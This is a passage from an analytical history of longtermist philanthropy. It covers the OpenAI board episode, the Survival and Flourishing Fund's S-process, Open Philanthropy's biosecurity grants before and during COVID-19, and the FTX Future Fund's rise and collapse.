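Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year in which Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who worked at the Georgetown centre, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had returned and Toner had left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, so the episode suggests that one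 seat among several could never have guaranteed much influence once OpenAI depended on investors and on employees with valuable shares.

The arrangement that gave a nonprofit board control of OpenAI has also changed. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the business, a stake worth roughly $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation still had no executive director in mid-2026 (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). Moskovitz and Tuna gained nothing financially because neither they nor their foundation own any of OpenAI, according to Forbes India.

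A harsher criticism is that the grant sped up the race it was supposed to make safer. Its defenders reply that OpenAI already existed, that its founders had promised far more than $30 million, and that without the grant it would have gone to investors earlier. These points make a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible, because a young laboratory with more money can run more experiments, and a grant from the best-known funder of AI safety may have reassured cautious researchers about working there.

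The forecast behind the grant was good. Nobody has shown publicly that the influence was worth $30 million, and very little of that influence can have remained by 2026.

### Volunteers and an algorithm

Open Philanthropy's staff could spend months on a single decision, which makes no sense for a small grant. At $50 an hour, the 100 hours that Dewey spent on MIRI's research would cost $5,000, which is 1 percent of a $500,000 grant but 25 percent of a $20,000 one.

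The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals who want a few months to study or do research. It pools donations from many people, and a committee of volunteers, most of whom have other jobs in the field, decides how to distribute them. The fund also supports organisations. In 2020 it gave MIRI $100,000, compared with about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. The volunteers can judge a little-known applicant quickly because they often know her or her colleagues, but this also means that they are often judging their friends' applications.

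Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had been a major donor to MIRI and had helped found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes a more mathematical approach to grantmaking, called the S-process. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* describes a round with six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

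Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the first dollar would do, how fast the value of each further dollar falls, and when extra money becomes useless. Recommenders discuss and revise their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the funders also draw curves, which show how much they value deferring to each recommender. An algorithm then calculates how much each applicant should get.

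A simplified example shows how this differs from taking a vote. Suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The algorithm gives out $100,000 at a time, alternating between Ana's and Ben's recommendations. Each $100,000 goes to the applicant that the recommender thinks would do the most good with it, given what each applicant already has. The table shows how many points of good Ana and Ben expect from each $100,000. Both think a third $100,000 would be worth at most two points to any applicant.

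| Applicant | Ana, first $100,000 | Ana, second $100,000 | Ben, first $100,000 | Ben, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Think tank | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Summer school | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

1. Ana's first step goes to the laboratory, for 10 points.
2. Ben's first step goes to the summer school, for 8. The laboratory already has $100,000, so more money for it is now worth only 5 to him.
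3. Ana's second step goes to the think tank, for 8, which beats another $100,000 for the laboratory at 7.
4. Ben's second step goes to the summer school again, for 6.

The summer school gets $200,000 and the other two get $100,000 each, even though Ana thinks the school is worthless. If the funder had averaged the two sets of scores, the laboratory and the think tank would have received $200,000 each and the school nothing. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the S-process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. If the funder trusted Ana more and gave her three of the four steps, the laboratory would get $200,000 and the others $100,000 each.

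Ana could do better by bluffing. If she pretends that the laboratory is worthless, her two steps go to the think tank. Ben still starts with the summer school, but on his second turn the laboratory has no money, so he gives it $100,000. By her real values, Ana now gets 24 points of good instead of 18, because Ben has paid for something she wanted. Open discussion makes such a bluff harder to keep up, and the funders can make grants that the algorithm did not recommend, but the method still depends on people entering honest numbers.

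### Who chose the questions

By 2021 a few donors and their advisers had paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk was dominated by one outlook, a mixture of longtermist ethics and faith in advanced technology that most people do not share. They wanted the field to separate the study of how humanity might die out from views about how good its future could be, include more kinds of people, and give the public a say in its recommendations. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly out of fear that funders would punish them or their institutions.

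Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors made a related case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. In their account, the same community recruits the researchers and produces much of the knowledge that makes its concerns look urgent.

The grants give this charge considerable support. Amodei judged proposals for the Future of Life Institute, reviewed MIRI's papers and advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI. Christiano also reviewed MIRI's papers and worked at OpenAI, and he led a project that won money in the institute's competition. Dewey helped to run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. This overlap left very few outsiders who could say that a whole line of research was a mistake, though it isn't sinister in a field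 of a few dozen people.

Open Philanthropy could repeat Karnofsky's point that the early backers of a neglected idea are often friends. It had supported MIRI partly because MIRI disagreed with everyone else, and it was pleased that the winners of the 2015 competition took different approaches. It was also wary of providing too much of any one group's budget. Tallinn's fund went further by building a process that protects minority opinions.

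This answers the complaint that the funders all backed the same methods. It answers Cremer and Kemp less well, because most of the disagreements they funded were about how to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, between people who already thought one was likely enough to work on. The S-process has the same limit, since the funders choose the recommenders and set the goal.

Other sources of money would have helped more, and there were early signs of them. Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include language like that of the 2015 competition in one of its calls for proposals. But universities and government agencies were unlikely to support MIRI, which grew more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and by 2020 the share was roughly 60 percent. The other grants that MIRI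 announced that April came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which belonged to the same small community.

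## 2015–2021: Biosecurity grants before and during COVID-19

Open Philanthropy had ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks when it entered the field in 2015. Government agencies, think tanks and academics were already working on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy could add very little to the billions of dollars that the US government spent each year, so it looked for work that existing funders were not supporting.

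Claire Zabel, who worked on the programme, told an effective altruist audience in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (2017) that most people in the field studied risks much smaller than the worst disasters. Until recently, she said, it had been "kind of taboo" to discuss scenarios with more than a million deaths. She thought this was partly because grants were hard to get, so researchers wanted their work to look relevant and focused on small outbreaks, which are more common than large ones. She added that many experts had left the field and young people struggled to enter it.

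She acknowledged a year later that biosecurity had far more people and money than AI safety, but she cared about how much of that work would help in the very worst cases. This is a fair question, but it makes the field's neglectedness depend on how narrowly a donor defines the problem.

### A name for the worst case

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998, coined the term "global catastrophic biological risk", or GCBR. Its definition, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, covers sudden and extraordinary disasters "beyond the collective capability" of governments and companies to control. The definition does not require an interest in future generations. Crystal Watson, a researcher at the centre, presented the idea to effective altruists in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018).

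Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity, welcomed the term in a short 2017 essay in the journal *Health Security*. She thought engineered pathogens might be more likely than natural outbreaks to cause such a disaster, and that the failure of other systems could make it worse. A catastrophe might not even involve many deaths if, for example, an organism made large numbers of people infertile. She wanted practical measures, including better diagnostic tests and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

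Zabel tied the concept more openly to longtermism. She was concerned with events that could permanently derail civilisation, which she expected would have to kill or severely harm a larger share of humanity than the 1918 influenza or either world war did. Ebola and Zika didn't qualify, and she thought antibiotic resistance didn't either, although it kills more than a million people a year. Bacteria are already under enormous pressure to evolve resistance, so any easy way to do so would probably evolve naturally before an attacker found it. She held this view with low confidence.

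### Why engineered pathogens came first

Zabel ranked deliberate attacks as the greatest danger, laboratory accidents second and natural outbreaks last. Like Berger, she took humanity's long survival as a sign that natural risks are low, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a disease wiping out another mammal species. People now have vaccines and drugs, and very deadly germs tend to kill their hosts or confine them to bed before they can infect many others. But air travel could now carry a disease everywhere, and countries that depend on one another for goods may be more fragile than before.

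Zabel admitted that the historical record is just as reassuring about deliberate attacks, but she gave more weight to changes in technology. Gene editing lets people make pathogens unlike anything in nature, and the price of synthetic DNA was falling. As that price falls, checking buyers' identities takes up a larger share of a supplier's costs, so suppliers have more reason to stop doing it.

Giving the past less weight makes sense when the danger is new, but the ranking then depends on a forecast of what people will be able to do and will want to do, and experts disagree about both. A 2015 study by the Hopkins centre found that specialists disagreed considerably about how likely a bioterrorist attack was. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) acknowledged that their extinction estimates in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* were rough, and these estimates could not settle the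 matter.

Zabel considered biological risks a smaller threat to the long-term future than AI, and a different kind of problem. A few laboratories might control the most advanced AI, whereas millions of people might one day be able to make a dangerous pathogen. Defenders have an advantage in that they can develop drugs and vaccines without the attackers' cooperation.

### What not to publish

People who work to prevent deliberate biological attacks have to be careful about describing them. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel explained two of Bostrom's ideas. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The "unilateralist's curse" is that when many well-meaning people can each take a harmful step, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to take it.

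Suppose that 20 researchers independently discover the same dangerous technique, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent*

Zabel gave an example from her own work. She wanted to show a document to someone who might become a valuable ally, and she thought the danger was minimal. One of her advisers disagreed, so she didn't share it.

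Zabel recognised that too much caution about sharing information makes it hard to recruit people and tell them what to work on. It also makes the funder's priorities hard to check. When someone asked in 2017 how much money an attacker would need to set up a laboratory, Zabel declined to say. Her refusal was probably wise, but it meant that an outsider who doubted that engineered pathogens were the main danger could not examine all of the reasoning.

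### Where the money went

These were some of the main grants up to the start of the pandemic.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million over three years | General support, with about a third for GCBR work |
| March 2017 | Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | $3.5 million over three years | General support |
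| October 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $6 million over three years | Its biosecurity programme |
| After July 2018 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $1.9 million over three years | Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and reducing threats from powerful actors |
| January 2019 | Sherlock Biosciences | Up to $17.5 million over five years, plus an investment | A test for any human virus |
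| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $20.2 million over three years | Policy research, advocacy and leadership training |
| February 2020 | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $2.97 million in two grants | General support |

The figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) and *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*, and from announcements by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of which is copied in Longterm Wiki. Good Ventures' *CHS* lists the second Hopkins grant at $19.5 million. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Hopkins centre's fellowship for young professionals since 2016.

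The first Hopkins grant changed the centre's sources of funding more than its size. It was worth about $5.3 million a year, but in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected the annual budget to rise by only about $2.7 million, to $8 million. Some of the grant replaced money from the centre's former host, and about $1.5 million a year would free staff from projects they considered less important. The centre had relied heavily on government contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought made it less candid about policy and took up too much of its leaders' time.

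The centre ranked catastrophic risks lower than its new donor, Open Philanthropy, did. The donor was content for two-thirds of the work to be on ordinary preparedness, because systems that detect outbreaks and distribute medicine might also stop an outbreak from becoming a global disaster.

NTI is a Washington nonprofit that works to prevent attacks with nuclear, biological and other weapons. It worked with the Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how well they could handle an epidemic. The Gates Foundation added $250,000. NTI says it also used the $1.9 million grant to hire Yassif to run the new projects.

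NTI later credited her with about $40 million of grants at Open Philanthropy that "rebuilt the field". Her grants had certainly given several institutions steadier funding, but that judgment comes from an organisation that received some of the money and then employed her. The same few people kept appearing in biosecurity, as they did in AI safety. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, co-wrote the extinction estimates and investigated the second Hopkins grant for Open Philanthropy.

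### A bet on a virus test

Sherlock Biosciences was a new company that used CRISPR, a gene-editing system, to recognise a virus's genetic material. Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences* describes the goal as a quick, cheap test that could identify any human virus in a patient's sample.

*Explaining Our Bet on Sherlock Biosciences' Innovations in Viral Diagnostics* (Youngs and Somerville, 2019) describes a man who returned to South Korea from the Middle East in 2015 and went to hospital. It took two weeks to find out that he had MERS, a dangerous coronavirus disease. By then the authorities had to quarantine about 17,000 people, and more than 30 died. A diagnosis within an hour might have prevented most of this.

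They didn't expect the market to pay for such a test. Of 14 Ebola tests that regulators approved in one epidemic, only two were available for the next, because companies couldn't make money from a disease that came and went. The grant therefore paid for the virus test, with agreed milestones, and the investment helped keep the company in business. The test's value for everyday medicine also made funding it easier to justify.

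### How the grants fared in the pandemic

On 13 March 2020, two days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, vipulnaik (2020) asked effective altruists how Open Philanthropy's grants had affected the response (*How has biosecurity/pandemic preparedness philanthropy helped with coronavirus*).

The grantees had warned people about pandemics before COVID-19. Amesh Adalja of the Hopkins centre described the traits of germs likely to cause a pandemic in *Pandemic Pathogens* (2018), and a report from his centre that year highlighted RNA viruses that spread through the air, a group that includes coronaviruses. In October 2019 the centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation ran Event 201, an exercise in which officials and executives responded to an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. The scenario was well chosen, but the exercise took place only about two months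 before the first reported cases. However, the centre had been running such exercises since 2001, so governments had received plenty of warnings.

The Global Health Security Index was a worse guide to how countries would handle the pandemic. Its first edition, also from October 2019, found no country fully prepared but ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from COVID-19. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws, and could not be used to predict whether leaders would use them well.

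Once the virus was spreading, Open Philanthropy paid for practical help. In March 2020 it recommended $250,000 for guidelines for local leaders, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Global Development*. In May it recommended $500,000 for NTI's COVID-19 work, which could include an online tool for local decision-makers. Watson and her colleagues at Hopkins published a widely cited plan for hiring 100,000 contact tracers, but by the time states had hired many of them, there were often too many cases to trace. Officials plainly used some of this work, but it is much harder to say how many infections it prevented, because officials also had advice from their own health agencies and many other experts.

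Sherlock's kit became the first CRISPR-based COVID-19 test to receive emergency authorisation from US regulators, in May 2020. But the company's later chief executive, Bryan Dechairo, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the kit "did not really compare to PCR", the standard laboratory method, and he moved the company towards home tests. Its first self-test was for sexually transmitted infections when OraSure Technologies bought the company in December 2024 (OraSure Technologies, 2024). Sherlock had shown that the technology worked, but it had not produced the universal virus test that Open Philanthropy wanted. Hits-based giving expects some grants to fail, so this one failure doesn't count against the approach.

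Open Philanthropy's science staff made a better prediction about vaccines. Zabel reported in 2018 that they had found few hard scientific barriers to making effective vaccines very quickly. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Open Philanthropy can take credit for the forecast, but the vaccines came from companies and government laboratories that had worked on the technology for years.

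Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the Center for a New American Security for a report on lessons from the US response to COVID-19. It also concluded that the pandemic had "strengthened our resolve" to prevent something worse. That is understandable, but it isn't evidence that the grants worked, because a successful response would also have been a reason to continue.

COVID-19 was also much milder than the disasters these donors feared most. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 percent of humanity. 80,000 Hours used a threshold of 10 percent, about 50 times that share. The pandemic therefore provides little evidence about work meant only for extreme cases, but it was a fair test of the ordinary preparedness that took up two-thirds of the first Hopkins grant. It also could not settle Zabel's ranking of causes, because scientists still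 disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

### Extreme attacks or ordinary outbreaks

Some biosecurity experts thought the focus on deliberate attacks was a mistake. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, complained in *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017) that bioterrorism was "back in fashion". She was responding to Gates's warnings about terrorists, and thought that states deserved more concern. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later argued in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people with the skill to make a weapon don't necessarily want to use one. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

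Lentzos's criticism applies less to Open Philanthropy than to Gates. Zabel included states among the possible attackers and thought effective altruists might find neglected work there, and the NTI grant was partly about state weapons. Batalis's point is harder to answer. If very few capable people want to cause mass death, a large increase in the number who could do it may add little risk. The usual reply is that one such person might be able to cause mass death with a contagious pathogen.

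Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2020 profile, defended the focus on extreme pandemics. He agreed that pandemics like COVID-19 deserved substantial resources, but argued that much larger ones were not so unlikely and could do far more damage, perhaps for much longer. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, likewise argues that most government health security spending doesn't target the worst risks.

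Other experts reject the choice between the two. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021) argues for handling natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together. In *Biosecurity, longtermism, and global catastrophic biological risks* (2021), Yassif calls on biosecurity experts and longtermists to work together to prevent laboratory accidents and weapons programmes.

Up to 2021, Open Philanthropy's grants mostly fit this compromise. Disease surveillance and faster tests help in both kinds of outbreak, and someone with no interest in the far future could have funded such work. The priorities conflict when a donor must choose between new antibiotics, which would save many lives in an ordinary year, and a stockpile of drugs for a virus that may never exist. Zabel expected such specific countermeasures to often help only with the largest risks. She also thought it reasonable for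 sceptics to worry that speculative concerns would draw money away from people who were already suffering.

The grants probably took little money away from ordinary public health, since much of the funding might otherwise have gone to work on other catastrophic risks. The loss of experts' time is a more serious concern, because part of the Hopkins grant paid staff to drop other projects, and an epidemiologist working on engineered pathogens has less time for influenza.

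## 2021–2022: The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

Until 2021, most of the money for longtermist grants came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Then Sam Bankman-Fried, still in his twenties, seemed to have made a fortune as large as theirs and to want to spend it on the same problems. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was the main owner of Alameda Research, a trading firm. MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, put Bankman-Fried's net worth at $24 billion and expected him to give away essentially all of it.

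80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give, which he had learned about as a student from a talk MacAskill gave at MIT in 2012. In 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing* argued that money for effective altruist causes had grown faster than the number of people able to use it, leaving an "overhang". Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, nearly five times as much as in 2015. Little of this was cash, and much of Bankman-Fried's share was his stake in FTX and digital tokens whose price depended on confidence in the company.

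### Fast grants through many hands

At the end of February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. The fund was one of the largest sums anyone had set aside for longtermism. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill was on his team of four. Both were philosophers who had argued for longtermism.

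The fund's main goal for 2022 was to learn how to give away money on a large scale. It held a competition for project ideas and an open call, in which anyone had three weeks to apply for any amount. It also tried regranting, in which chosen individuals recommend grants from a budget the fund gives them. It offered the first 21 regrantors between $250,000 and a few million dollars each (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). The program soon had more than 100 regrantors, some with smaller budgets. Staff checked their proposals for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours.

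In one case, a regrantor came across a Berkeley law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. Staff approved the grant within a day, in time for the student to turn down a law firm's offer. He received $175,000 for work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

These figures come from the fund's June 2022 update and cover its first four months, including investments as well as grants. Because of rounding, some columns add up to slightly more than the total.

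| Method | All areas | AI | Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million | 11 grants, $1 million |
| Open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million | 16 grants, $12 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million | 3 grants, $18 million |
| Total | 262 grants, $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million | 30 grants, $30 million |

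AI received the most grants, but biosecurity received more money than AI. The average was about $260,000 per grant for AI and $1 million for biosecurity. A third of the biosecurity total was one investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. The AI grants included up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. Effective altruism itself received more than either field, $34 million, of which about $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

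The open call disappointed the staff. More than 1,700 people applied and the fund accepted 4 percent. Reviewing the applications took about twice as long as planned. The staff had hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs from outside the movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in it. A commenter pointed out that the three-week application window gave someone with a job very little time to learn about the fund and plan an organisation.

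The staff were most excited about regranting, because it took less of their time and led them to people they had never heard of. However, more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The programme therefore seems to have helped more with finding new grantees than with broadening the range of opinion about what to fund.

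### Lobbying and elections

Bankman-Fried's plan for preventing pandemics included lobbying as well as grants. His brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that lobbied the US government to spend more on prevention. *Guarding Against Pandemics*, the nonprofit's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its founders as committed to reducing global catastrophic biological risks. In 2021 the nonprofit pressed Congress to make a large first payment towards President Biden's $65 billion preparedness plan.

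Biden had called for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. By August, Democrats in Congress were considering cutting $25 billion of it, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). The nonprofit ran advertisements in the home states of two wavering senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema. *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, reports that the nonprofit hired 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying in 2022.

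This was hits-based giving applied to politics. If spending $1 million raises the chance of a $30 billion programme by more than 1 in 30,000, the expected gain in public funding exceeds the amount spent. But the programme needed support that lobbyists could not easily supply. The American Prospect noted that pandemic prevention had no popular constituency, which makes even a small, cost-effective item easy to cut. In 2022 the journalist Theodore Schleifer, quoted by Election Law Blog, judged that the effort had "basically failed to date".

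The brothers then tried to influence who was elected to Congress. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* explains that the nonprofit endorsed candidates in both parties, and that Protect Our Future, a political action committee that Sam Bankman-Fried funded, campaigned for some of the Democrats. The committee spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who had worked on AI policy and had ties to effective altruism. He lost the Democratic primary in May 2022 by a wide margin.

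Many Democrats suspected that Bankman-Fried's real aim was to protect cryptocurrency. He had also given $2 million to an industry committee that backed crypto-friendly candidates, and he testified to Congress about regulation. He could have wanted both to protect crypto and to prevent pandemics, and his spending alone is not enough to tell which mattered more to him. The suspicion still hurt the cause of pandemic prevention, because some politicians now saw it as a crypto billionaire's pet project.

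### "Judicious ambition"

The new money changed the advice that effective altruists gave one another. In his May 2022 article, MacAskill recalled the movement's first Oxford office, a badly lit basement where staff on £15,000 a year ate baguettes and hummus. "Frugality is now comparatively less valuable," he wrote. He argued that saving time had become more valuable, as had projects that could absorb a lot of money, even if each dollar achieved less, and he recommended an attitude of "judicious ambition".

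He also wanted funders to test ideas by paying for them. Suppose a donor makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The remaining grant reveals a project that can use $100 million and do 20 percent more good per dollar than the donor's next-best option. That discovery is worth an extra $20 million, twice the $10 million spent on the grants.

He made a similar case for spending on recruitment. A student retreat that costs $200 a head pays for itself if each student has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of donating $100 million because of it, and he thought the real chance was far higher. He added that if 7,000 people had pledged to give to charity and only Bankman-Fried kept his promise, the average pledge would still be worth $2 million. However, a $24 billion fortune divided by 7,000 is about $3.4 million.

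These calculations allow for unexpected gains but not for losses. A movement that looks for people capable of making billions may also attract someone who loses billions of other people's money, and the retreat calculation leaves out that risk. The $2 million average depended entirely on one man's fortune, so after November 2022 the same method would have valued a pledge at close to nothing.

MacAskill mentioned that FTX might crash, and he worried that extravagance would put off morally serious people and that researchers would start to believe whatever attracted funding. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He also praised Bankman-Fried for being a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla, although Bankman-Fried shared a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas.

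80,000 Hours had given similar advice about careers. EA Forum's *Ambition* dates Todd's article on the subject to 12 November 2021, about a year before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The current, revised version of 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* supports long shots with much the same argument used for hits-based giving, but tells readers to first rule out paths that might do serious harm.

### November 2022

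On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its holdings, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them, because Alameda had secretly taken about $8 billion of their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and said that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. One grantee, the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, which supports the online education of gifted children in India, had expected several years of funding. It learned the news from the Effective Altruism Forum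 and began looking for other donors, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*.

Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk that they might have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can often reclaim what an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it failed, even from people who knew nothing about a fraud. Someone who sold FTX a computer at a fair price can normally keep the payment because FTX got something of equal value, which isn't true of a donation to a charity. Some grantees therefore didn't know whether they could safely pay salaries from money already in their accounts.

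FTX's new managers sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They also tried to recover almost $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The largest known settlement was with Effective Ventures, the legal parent of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. It returned about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

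Other funders filled some of the gap. Open Philanthropy invited applications from organisations that had lost funding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast decisions, and Nonlinear, a small charity, set up an emergency fund for the people in most immediate trouble. But less money was available for longtermist work overall, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its funding bar, so a project that the Future Fund would have supported in June might no longer qualify for funding anywhere.

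In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan refused to treat the prospect of repaying customers as an excuse, reasoning that gambling successfully with stolen money does not undo the theft. The estate later repaid most customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, helped by rising prices for its assets, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic.

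### Whether large stakes licensed the fraud

Critics argued that longtermism had given Bankman-Fried a reason to steal, and such a reason is easy to construct. Open Philanthropy's estimate of the value of its last longtermist dollar implies a cost of $2 per life saved. At that price, $8 billion would save four billion lives in expectation, which would far outweigh any loss to FTX's customers.

There is evidence that he reasoned in something like this way. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, told the court that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried accepted, and he was prepared to keep playing. Each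 round raises the expected value by 2 percent, but the chance that anything survives ten rounds is:

*0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 840*

Other evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried was driven by ordinary ambition. A former Alameda colleague, commenting below Beckstead and colleagues' statement, wrote that he had always seemed "a lot more interested in power than in doing good", but told readers to give this impression hardly any weight. Days after the bankruptcy, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he largely agreed. He later said she had misunderstood him.

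How the money was spent doesn't settle the question either. The $132 million the Future Fund had committed by June was less than 2 percent of the missing deposits, and Alameda had spent far more on repaying lenders and making investments. But someone who sincerely planned to multiply his wealth before giving it away would also have given little at that stage.

MacAskill's main reply was that he and other longtermists had always rejected such reasoning. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, he wrote that people should not do harm based on naive calculations about good consequences. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do also applies only to choices that break no serious moral constraint. MacAskill has also cited Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed dozens of convicted executives and found that few had weighed the pros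 and cons of their crimes.

These replies show that longtermism does not entail fraud, and that its leading advocates said so before anyone knew about the fraud at FTX. They are less convincing as a response to the charge that longtermism makes fraud easier to rationalise. The constraint is a separate belief, so a reader can reject it and still accept the calculations about future value. If high enough stakes can override the constraint, it does little to restrain someone who thinks the whole future is always at stake.

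A second reply is that the fraud was a disaster even by Bankman-Fried's own standards. One commenter pointed out that he seemed to treat zero as the worst possible result of a risk, when a gamble for charity can have a negative return. The commenter was right, since the fraud left thousands of people worse off and damaged the causes he claimed to serve. But this argument deters fraud only if the person considering it calculates honestly and expects to get caught.

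Risk neutrality, the willingness to take any bet with a higher expected value, has a closer connection to FTX than longtermism does. Bankman-Fried said that a donor should be much less cautious with money than an ordinary investor, because a second billion can help almost as many people as the first. 80,000 Hours now gives the example of trading a certain $2 billion for a 20 percent chance of $10 billion. The expected sums are equal, but if ten times the money does only twice the good, as Karnofsky once guessed for AI safety, then five times the money does about 1.6 times the good. The bet would do roughly a third as much good as the certain $2 billion:

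*0.2 × 1.6 ≈ 0.32*

A donor who wanted to fund only bednets could make the same mistake. Longtermism makes it more tempting because an enormous future seems to offer unlimited uses for money, but even that would not justify betting customers' deposits. The fraud is not evidence about whether future people matter or how large the risks from AI and pandemics are.

Effective altruists still disagree about how much blame their movement deserves. In the comments on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX*, one person claimed that effective altruists, about one in a million of the world's people, had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history, but that statistic rests on a single case. The same commenter argued more convincingly that effective altruists had supplied FTX with staff, resources and an ideology that could justify the crime. Another replied that Bankman-Fried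 had defrauded the movement too and that nobody in it had encouraged him, which could be true even if the movement had helped FTX in these ways.

### What people knew

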